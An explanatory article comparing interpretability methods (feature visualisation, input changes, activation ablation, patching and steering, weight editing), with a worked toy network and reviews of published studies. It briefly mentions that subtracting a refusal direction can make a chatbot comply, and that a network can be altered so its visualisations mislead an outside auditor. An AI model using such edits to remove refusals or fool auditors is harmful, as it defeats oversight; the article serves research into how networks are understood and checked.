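# Editing activations and weights to explain neural networks, compared with feature visualisation and input changes

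## What each method changes, and what its result can show

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network is a program made up mostly of numbers, often billions of them, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the network can read these numbers, but reading them is not enough to explain why the network mislabels a particular photograph, or refuses one request and answers the next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of this research that tries to reverse-engineer the network's internal computation, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form.

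Researchers have four main ways to explain a neural network. They can synthesise an input that strongly excites one part of it, which is called feature visualisation. They can change a real input and watch the output. They can change the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Or they can decompose, and sometimes change, its weights, the numbers set by training. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject back to 1986, when the researchers who popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, checked their small networks by inspecting every internal number. Networks soon became too large for this. Visualisation spread in the 2000s, methods that score the parts of an input followed in the 2010s, and experiments that intervene inside the network started to become more common around 2017.

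Mueller and colleagues regard the older visualisation and input-based methods as ways to generate hypotheses about the kinds of input a network is sensitive to. They regard the newer interventions as ways to find out where and how the network turns an input into behaviour. This contrast is the main argument for intervening inside the network, but how far it holds depends on what a researcher wants to establish, because the four methods do not all address the same question.

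### From input to output

A network is a chain of simple calculations. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. A first layer of units computes new numbers from it, the next layer computes from those, and so on until the output. An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how activations follow from one another. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function:

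h = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the unit outputs zero until the sum passes a threshold. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay the same for every input, while the activation h varies with the input.

A unit is a single neuron, or one channel of a convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across an image). A network may spread one concept over many units, so researchers also work with directions, which are weighted combinations of units treated as one internal variable. One popular tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are usually called features.

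In a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, the chain has a backbone. Every layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own results back to it. Leaving out some rescaling, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do, one layer's update is

new stream = old stream + a + m

where a is the output of the attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and m is the output of the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out, or swap it for another, and then let the later layers carry on from the altered sum.

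Mueller and colleagues treat this whole chain as a causal graph, with the input as the cause, the output as the effect, and everything between them as possible mediators: intermediate variables through which the cause has its effect. The usual measure of a mediator's importance is its indirect effect. Run the network on an input x, let the mediator z take its natural value z1, and record some measure m of the output. Run it again on the same input, but force z to another value z2. The indirect effect is the difference:

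IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed rather than observed.

### What the researcher changes

| Method | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | The input as a whole, step by step | The weights | The activation of a chosen unit or direction, and the input that drives it highest |
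| Input modification | Part of a real input, by deleting, masking or replacing it | The weights and the rest of the input | The change in the output |
| Activation editing | One or more internal activations during a run | The input, the weights, and whatever the network computed before the edit | The change in the output, or in later activations |
| Weight analysis and editing | Nothing while reading or decomposing; some of the weights while editing | The other weights and the test inputs | The connections themselves; after an edit, the change in output over many inputs |

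Activations can be edited in several ways. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the network's behaviour. An activation edit lasts only as long as the experimenter keeps applying it, whereas a weight edit stays in the network and can affect every later run.

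Zhang and colleagues point out that an ablation done to diagnose a cause is identical to one done to suppress a behaviour. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that served both purposes. An image model for skin lesions misclassified a melanoma when the word "regular" appeared on the picture. A component that responds to text had the highest attribution score, a gradient-based estimate of how much each component matters. The score did not establish whether this component caused the error. Setting its activation to zero restored the correct class, which showed that the component had caused the error for that one image and also corrected the prediction.

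### Five kinds of claim

Suppose researchers study a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests. They might report any of the following:

- A selectivity claim states which inputs make a part active. "This direction is active on requests for help with weapons."
- An input-dependence claim states which parts of the input the output depends on. "Without the word 'explosive', the chatbot would have answered."
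- A mediation claim states that an internal variable carries the effect of the input to the output. "Dangerous wording leads to refusal by way of this direction."
- A mechanism claim states how the parts compute the result, step by step. "These attention heads pick out the dangerous noun and write to the direction; later layers read it and make an apology more likely."
- A control claim states that a given change will alter behaviour in a predictable way. "Subtracting this direction will make the chatbot comply with requests of this type."

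None of these follows from another, partly because they need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest rung is observation (does A go together with B?), the middle one is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top one is the counterfactual (in this case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper also uses refusal as its running example. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since something earlier may influence both the activations and the refusal. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the edit works under the test conditions, but this doesn't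 show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack.

The ladder does not explain every difference between claims. Mediation, mechanism and control claims may all rest on interventions, but a mediation claim is about a route that the network uses, a mechanism claim is about the calculation along that route, and a control claim is about what someone outside the network can make it do.

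### A network small enough to check by hand

An invented network, which comes from no published work, makes these gaps visible. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, between 0 and 1. In the data they always agree, so the network receives pairs such as (0.3, 0.3) and (1, 1) and never a mixed pair. The rest of it is:

- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1)
- h3 = ReLU(h2 − 1)
- y = 2·h2 + 5·h3

The unit h1 has an output weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to y. The input x2 has no connection to anything.

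| Run | x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Input that maximises h2, starting from (0.1, 0.1) | 1, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Delete x1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete x2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate h1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablate h2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set h2 to 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The easiest way to find out what h2 responds to is to collect the data examples that activate it most. The top example is (1, 1), but the two inputs always match in the data, so no number of examples can show which one matters. Feature visualisation instead follows the gradient of h2, which is the rate at which h2 changes as each input changes. The gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so the search pushes x1 to its limit and leaves x2 where it was. The result, (1, 0.1), supports the correct claim that h2 responds only to x1, which the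 data examples could not support. But the search gives the same result for h1, which has no effect on the output.

Deleting the inputs one at a time correctly shows that y depends on x1 and not on x2, but it too fails to distinguish h1 from h2. It also relies on the input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data. This causes no error here. But if the network had another unit, ReLU(x1 − x2), feeding into y, deleting x2 would switch that unit on, and the change in y would reflect a state that ordinary data never produce.

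Ablation separates the two units. On the input (1, 1), the indirect effect of h1 is 0 and that of h2 is 2. Observation alone would have missed this, because y is always exactly twice h1 on ordinary data. A probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from the activations, would predict the output perfectly from h1, even though h1 plays no part in producing it.

In the last row, doubling h2 to 2 raises y from 2 to 9, where one might expect 4. Of that 9, 5 comes through h3, a unit that is never active on ordinary data because h2 never exceeds 1. A route that is inactive on ordinary inputs but can be activated by an intervention is called a dormant pathway. Setting h2 to 2 takes the network outside its natural distribution, which is the range of inputs or activations that occur when it runs on ordinary data. The result correctly shows that forcing h2 to 2 makes the output 9, but it is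 misleading evidence about how the network normally reaches its answer. It puts the effect of one extra unit of h2 at 7, while the effect over the natural range is 2. Smaller edits can have the same problem. Adding 0.5 to h2 raises y by 1 on the input (0.2, 0.2) and by 3.5 on (1, 1).

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) states that treating an edit as evidence about a model's natural mechanism assumes the model could plausibly be in the edited state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, find that common editing methods often break this assumption. However, an unnatural state need not be harmful. For example, patching h2 from a run on (0.3, 0.3) into a run on (1, 1) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.3. Each value is ordinary, but the two never occur together. The output is 0.6, the same as on (0.3, 0.3), because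 no later computation uses h1.

Reading the weights shows several of these facts without an experiment, including the zero after h1, the missing connections from x2, and the route through h3 with its threshold of 1. Setting the output weight of h3 to zero closes that route. This edit leaves y unchanged on every ordinary input, and forcing h2 to 2 now gives 4. The weights do not contain the data, however, so the four equations alone cannot show that x1 stops at 1 or that the two inputs agree. If x1 sometimes reached 2, the network would use h3 on ordinary inputs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) also argue that the weights of real models do not by themselves determine which components the model uses. They add that a real weight matrix can be split into parts in many different ways, a difficulty that the toy network is too small to show.

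### The same gaps in real networks

Researchers who study image classifiers have disagreed about how closely a unit's selectivity is related to its causal role. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments that silenced single units and found little relationship between the loss in accuracy and each unit's class selectivity, meaning how strongly it favours one category of image over the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because silencing a unit selective for beds badly damaged the recognition of bed-related classes, and an average over all classes can hide such damage. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since the earlier line of work also found a correlation, of about 0.22 in magnitude, when it measured the loss for the worst-hit class. Some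 selective units were critical for one class, while many others were unimportant.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports a test by Leavitt and Morcos that avoids ablation. They penalised class selectivity during training, and the networks still performed well with little of it, sometimes better than before. This is good evidence that networks do not need selective units, but weaker evidence about whether a network that has them uses them.

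A feature's selectivity is also an unreliable guide to its control over the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave SAE features from two language models an input score and an output score. Both scores start from the words that a feature's direction points to in the model's vocabulary. The input score is high if those words also activate the feature, and the output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce them. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature that fires on variants of "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". Amplifying another feature, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write fluently about hair.

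Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, wrote separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what the feature promotes when amplified. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features, and the two meanings were not equivalent in 70.7 per cent of these. Most of the differing meanings were still related (63.7 per cent of the 215), as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes names such as Malibu and Kauai. About 7 per cent had no established connection; one of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A language model helped to sort the pairs, so the exact split is somewhat uncertain.

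Studies of fact editing test whether finding where a model carries a fact (mediation) helps researchers change it (control). To change a stored fact, such as a footballer's club, researchers first look for where the model carries it, using causal tracing. They corrupt the footballer's name, then restore internal states to see which ones bring back the right answer. Then they edit the weights at that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing results explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in editing success once the choice of layer was taken into account. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report a milder mismatch in models that fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose them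 by direct measurement. Even at a good site, edits that worked for one-token answers (a token is a word or piece of a word) degraded as answers grew longer, because the model then passes through half-filled states that the edit was not optimised for.

Inferring a model's mechanism from control over its output is no more secure than the reverse. Joshi and colleagues argue that a steering vector that reliably produces refusal or politeness may still mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model does not ordinarily take. Patching has a similar limit, because patching one set of components may be enough to change the output when patching another set would have done so equally well.

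Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions a researcher must make to interpret a patching result as a mechanism: that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen output measure reflects the property being studied. None of the ten papers they audited set out its assumptions in a dedicated section, though six discussed them in part. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, so the sample illustrates the omission but can't show how common it is. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half allows a stronger reading than the method supports. They attribute this to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field, in which a verb such as "encodes" can mean anything from a correlation to a cause, rather than to unreliable experiments.

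## Feature visualisation: synthesising inputs that excite a unit

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out two drawbacks of collecting the images that activate a unit most. It is unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them, and sometimes only part of each image contributes to the activation, which is hard to tell by looking. They proposed constructing an image by optimisation instead, a method they called activation maximisation. Most feature visualisation still relies on it.

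### Activation maximisation step by step

Erhan and colleagues look for the input

x* = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and "arg max" stands for the input at which h is highest, as distinct from the height itself. The weights stay fixed. The condition ‖x‖ = ρ holds the overall intensity of the image constant, since otherwise the search could excite many units simply by making every pixel value larger. The search goes like this:

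1. Fill the image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of h for every pixel.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the fixed intensity, for which Erhan and colleagues took the average over their dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Training uses the same kind of gradient, but it adjusts the weights and leaves the inputs alone.

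For example, a unit might compute h = 3·x1 + 4·x2 from two inputs, with ρ = 1. At the starting point (1, 0), the activation is 3. One step of size 0.1, followed by rescaling, leads to about (0.96, 0.29) and raises the activation to 4.04. The next step raises it to 4.56, and further steps approach (0.6, 0.8), where h reaches its maximum of 5. These coordinates are the unit's weights, 3 and 4, divided by 5. The visualisation of a first-layer unit is therefore a picture of its weights.

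There is no such shortcut for deeper units, because their activation can have many separate peaks and gradient ascent may stop at a minor one. To test how serious this problem was, Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for units in the third layer of two early kinds of deep network, trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and it mostly excited the unit it came from. The result surprised them, and they wondered whether they had been lucky. These networks were small, with inputs of at most 28 by 28 pixels, and units in larger image classifiers turned out to be more complicated.

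### Making the images legible

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1), an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In such a network, plain gradient ascent produces an image that excites the unit strongly but is full of noise and fine repeating patterns. These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often invisible changes that make a classifier misclassify them. Olah and colleagues did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they suspected the layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling pixels, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

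Researchers therefore maximise the activation minus a penalty:

J(x) = h(x) − λ·R(x)

The regulariser R is large for images with a property the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets how much R counts against the activation. Each step adds a small multiple of the gradient of J to the image. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is small for smooth images and large for noise. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress sharp edges that the unit may respond to, so some researchers use a filter that smooths the image but preserves edges.

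Another method shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step. These small changes are enough to remove much of the noise, because they disrupt patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. The outline of an ear still excites the unit after such a change.

The most realistic images come from learned priors. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched among the outputs of a second network, a generator that had learned to produce natural-looking images, instead of among all possible arrangements of pixels. The resulting pictures look almost real, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. If the generator has learned that dogs' eyes come with dogs' noses, it will tend to draw the nose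 even for a unit that responds only to eyes.

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale. The search without any penalty is at one end. It avoids misleading correlations but produces images unlike anything the network receives in use. Dataset examples, at the other end, are entirely realistic but contain every correlation in the data. A published visualisation lies somewhere in between, and where it lies depends on choices the researcher made partly by eye.

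Another technique is to adjust the strengths of the image's Fourier components (the waves, from coarse to fine, that add up to the image) instead of its pixels, and to scale them so that the fine ones no longer dominate. The goal of the search and the peaks of the activation stay the same, but the search tends to end at different peaks.

The researcher also has to decide whether to maximise one neuron at one position, a whole channel across the image, an entire layer, or the score for an output class. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the raw score than by maximising the probability. They suggest that the search may raise the probability of "dog" by removing evidence for other classes, or that the probability may be harder to optimise.

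### More than one image per unit

A single optimised image can be a genuine example of what excites a unit and still mislead, because it may show only one of several things that do. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise a batch of images together and add a term that rewards them for being different. For each image, they take the activations of some layer and compute how strongly every pair of channels i and j is active in the same places:

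G(i, j) = sum over positions p of layer(p, i) · layer(p, j)

The table of these numbers, the Gram matrix, records textures and combinations of features while ignoring where in the image they occur. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between the tables of different images:

C = − sum over all pairs a ≠ b of cos(G_a, G_b)

where the cosine is 1 for two tables with the same proportions and smaller the more they differ. The search then maximises the activations and C jointly.

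For one unit of GoogLeNet, the diverse set of visualisations helped by suggesting that the unit detects fur texture. Some of the images had no eyes and one had an upward curve, but all shared a fur texture. From the ordinary visualisation alone, which contained two eyes and downward-curving edges, a reader might have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Dataset examples broadly confirmed the fur interpretation, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

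Pushing the images to differ also has side effects. It can add unrelated objects, such as stray eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways, for example by mixing types of ball instead of showing a football in one image and a golf ball in another. Some units also respond to things with no common theme. One unit in a later layer responded to the faces of cats and foxes, and also to car bodies. Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons may be the wrong parts to interpret, and they applied the same search to directions in activation space. Random directions often seemed interpretable too, though less often than single neurons.

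### Causes and companions

Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthesising images, rather than relying on dataset images that excite the unit, is that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit's top photographs all show dogs' faces, it may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes, and the photographs can't show which because eyes and faces appear together. If only the eyes raise the activation, nothing in the optimisation favours adding the rest of the face.

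The small invented network described earlier supports the argument, because the search identified x1 and the top examples could not. But that case was unusually favourable, as the search needed no regulariser and h2 depended on a single input in the simplest possible way. In a real network, the regulariser can reintroduce correlations, and the image shows what activates the unit most strongly, which may differ from what activates it at ordinary levels. Even a perfect visualisation shows only what causes the unit's activation, and the unit may, like h1, have no effect on the output.

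### What people can predict from the images

Informative visualisations should let people predict how a unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed each participant a set of reference images for a channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it least. In one condition the references were synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and in another they were photographs from ImageNet. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, with a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly.

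In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with synthetic references (plus or minus 4, two standard errors) and 92 per cent with natural ones (plus or minus 2). Without references they were close to chance. Natural images also made them more confident and, on correct trials, about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly in 72 per cent of trials with synthetic references and 91 per cent with natural ones. With a single reference image instead of nine, and no weakly activating images for contrast, both scores fell, but participants still did better with natural images.

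Specialists who knew such networks did no better with the synthetic images than lay people, which makes it less likely that visualisations work only for a trained eye. There was also little evidence that a poor choice of channels held the synthetic images back. Channels hand-picked as especially interpretable scored only slightly better than random ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

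These numbers are good evidence that synthetic images carry information, since 72 to 82 per cent is well above guessing. They are weaker evidence that photographs show what *causes* the activation, because the new images were photographs from the extreme ends of the channel's range, and a participant could match them to natural references by shared backgrounds or other features that often accompany the cause. Borowski and colleagues replied that explanations mostly have to deal with natural inputs, which is reasonable if the aim is prediction but doesn't answer the argument about causes.

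In response to comments from reviewers and audiences on this study, the same group ran a second one to test causal understanding. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a uniform colour. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. Both copies have nearly the same background, so participants could no longer rely on recognising the general type of scene and had to know which part of the picture matters to the unit.

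The study involved 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of the five conditions of the main experiment:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic visualisations | 67 or 68% (±4) |
| Natural photographs, photographs blurred except for the most important patch, or a mix of synthetic and natural images | 66 to 67% (±3 to 5) |
| None | 60% (±3) |

The first figure is 68 in the paper's abstract and 67 in its results section. With either figure, visualisations helped a little, but no more than ordinary photographs. The people who designed the task did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' results. A simple rule that always chose the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63 per cent of the time without any references.

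This result is direct evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a special insight into causes. One finding is in favour of synthetic images: photographs' advantage in the earlier study disappeared once the task concerned the part of the image that matters. However, the two tasks differ in other ways, and the second may have been too hard to reveal small differences. Scores varied considerably between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had clearly different effects on the activation. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that a square of fixed size often covers the important region only roughly.

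In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people a similar prediction task for nine image models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models did better than Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), which dates from the mid-2010s.

### How the network processes a synthetic image

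Tests with human judges can't separate the quality of the images from people's skill at reading them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that needs no human judges. The premise is that if the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network handles cats, feeding it back into the network should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do.

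They ran the check on output units of Inception-V1, where there is no doubt about what a unit should respond to, because training assigns each one to a single class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each with the method of Olah and colleagues, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. At every layer they measured how similarly two images rank the activations from weakest to strongest (Spearman's rank correlation). They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, pairs from different classes, and pairs of a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. Putting the third number on a scale set by the other two gives

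score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a synthetic cat is about as similar to photographs of cats as a pizza is. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Because the score is a ratio, small differences change it a lot in layers where the two baselines are close together, so Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers with almost no gap.

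To test whether the visualisations score badly simply because they look unlike the training data, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for the network, and NINCO contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Even in NINCO, same-class photographs resembled one another more than visualisations resembled photographs of their class, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of data does not produce the low scores. The visualisations may still score badly because synthetic images are much stranger than anything in NINCO.

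Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. This seems right about mechanism for the images they tested, since the activations that a synthetic cat produces are a poor guide to how the network gets from a photograph of a cat to the answer "cat". The check is weaker evidence about selectivity, because the invented network's visualisation, (1, 0.1), was also unlike anything in the data and still identified the right input. Some dissimilarity is expected if the search works as intended, because an image that leaves out the sofa will not activate the units that respond to sofas. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences in the early layers, where units respond to edges and textures. They object that the similarity is also missing in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of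 objects.

A visualisation could pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass because it activates the usual units, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Top-activating photographs pass automatically because they are natural images, and they can mislead in the same way. The check covers only the output units of one network, with one visualisation method, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

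### What a maximum leaves open

Better regularisers might produce images that pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that a more basic problem would remain, because one can infer little about the rest of a function from its highest point.

One analysis models a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to each possible input, and assumes that visualisation works perfectly. The researcher then knows which inputs produce the lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. The question is how well anyone could use this information to predict f(x) for another input x. Simply guessing the midpoint between the minimum and maximum activations always gives an error of at most half the range.

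They prove in their first theorem that for many classes of function, no strategy is guaranteed to do better. For any rule and any function f, the same class contains another function with the same four values for which the rule's prediction is off by at least half the range on some input. Their second theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to be right even on the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

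The proof needs only two functions. For a single input x between 0 and 1, take

- f1(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)
- f2(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

Both functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a visualisation that reports only these two points is the same for both. But at x = 0.5, f1 is still 0 and only then starts to climb, while f2 has climbed from the start and already reached 1. Any prediction of the value at 0.5 is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. Even a prediction of only "high" or "low" is wrong for one of them. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as the input increases, doesn't help, because both functions are tiny neural networks that never decrease. Each function also reaches its minimum or maximum at other points, but adding a very slight slope would remove these ties and leave the argument almost unchanged.

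Geirhos and colleagues work through increasingly strong assumptions about f:

| What the researcher knows about f | Can one reliably predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can one tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
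| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the inputs grow (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex, so it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
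| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the guaranteed error is smaller, a quarter of the range instead of half. The row for affine functions with several inputs depends on pixel values having limits. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the functions x1 and 1 − x2 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the problem can disappear if the search limits the image in another way. In the earlier example 3·x1 + 4·x2, where the overall intensity was fixed, the best input was proportional to the weights, and the weights determine the function everywhere.

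The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't settle how far visualisations can be trusted in practice. They prove that a misleading partner exists for almost every function, but they don't show how often training produces one. They also measure the error at the worst possible input, which may be an image that no camera would ever take. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily find, but they acknowledge that the average case is unsolved. The theorems are also consistent with the success of Borowski and colleagues' participants, because people can have expectations about images that happen to suit many units in a particular network. But people have no way to know in advance for which units those expectations fail.

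Geirhos and colleagues extend the proof from synthetic images to the five or ten photographs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly. The same reasoning applies to activation edits at a few chosen values, because a few extreme measurements do not determine a function. In the invented network, setting h2 to 0 gives an output of 0 and setting it to 2 gives 9. A researcher who assumed a straight line between these points would predict 4.5 at h2 = 1, but the true output is 2.

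The theory suggests that units whose responses are closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units with human interpretability scores from the study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. They started the usual search from a highly activating photograph and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search had better human scores, with a moderate correlation of 0.36 in magnitude. A second measure, how far the whole search path deviated from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because the two measures disagree.

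### Exploring and confirming

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation on its own "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and that researchers should combine it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues agree. Defenders of the method can therefore reply that its critics are attacking a claim nobody made. But the 2017 article also made the stronger claim that optimisation separates causes from correlations, and the occlusion experiment is evidence against the practical value of that claim, at least for human readers.

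Geirhos and colleagues themselves call visualisations useful for analysing what is inside a network. They recommend using them for exploration, to form hypotheses that later experiments can refute, and advise against treating an image as confirmation. For the unit that seemed to detect dogs' heads, for example, the first image suggested one hypothesis, the diverse set suggested another, and photographs showed which was right.

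An outside auditor has another reason for caution. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations change while its behaviour on natural images stays almost the same. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) showed this too in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, where the alterations also changed the natural images that most excited a unit and reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Combining synthetic images with photographs is therefore sensible for researchers who study their own networks, but it gives less protection to a regulator who receives a network from somebody else.

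The methods have also improved since 2017. Fel and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the strengths of the image's coarse and fine waves at values typical of photographs and optimises only how the waves line up. It produces more natural images for large networks in which the older method struggles. Geirhos and colleagues ran their processing check only on the 2017 method, so its poor result may not apply to MACO. The theorems are more likely to apply, because MACO still looks for inputs that maximise an activation.

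### Top-activating text

Language models need a different procedure because gradient ascent changes the input in small steps, which works for pixels, but a slightly altered word is no longer text. Researchers usually use dataset examples instead. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that most activate a unit or direction, and write a short label for what the passages have in common. A textbook chapter, also called *Feature Visualization*, describes neurons found this way that fired at the end of a line or inside web addresses. Today another language model often writes the label, and some labels describe a feature's effect on the output instead of the text that activates it.

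The problem of companions fully applies to labels based on top examples, since no optimisation separates the cause from its surroundings. These labels also depend on the choice of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words. The top sentences for a neuron often appeared to share one simple concept, but the top sentences from a different dataset could share a different concept just as convincingly. Someone who had looked at only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt a clear label based on it.

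Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to a complicated property that sentences in film reviews and encyclopedia articles have to varying degrees. The review sentences that excite it most might all be complaints about endings, while the top encyclopedia sentences might all be about rivers. Both themes would be real patterns in the top examples, but neither would be the property the neuron responds to.

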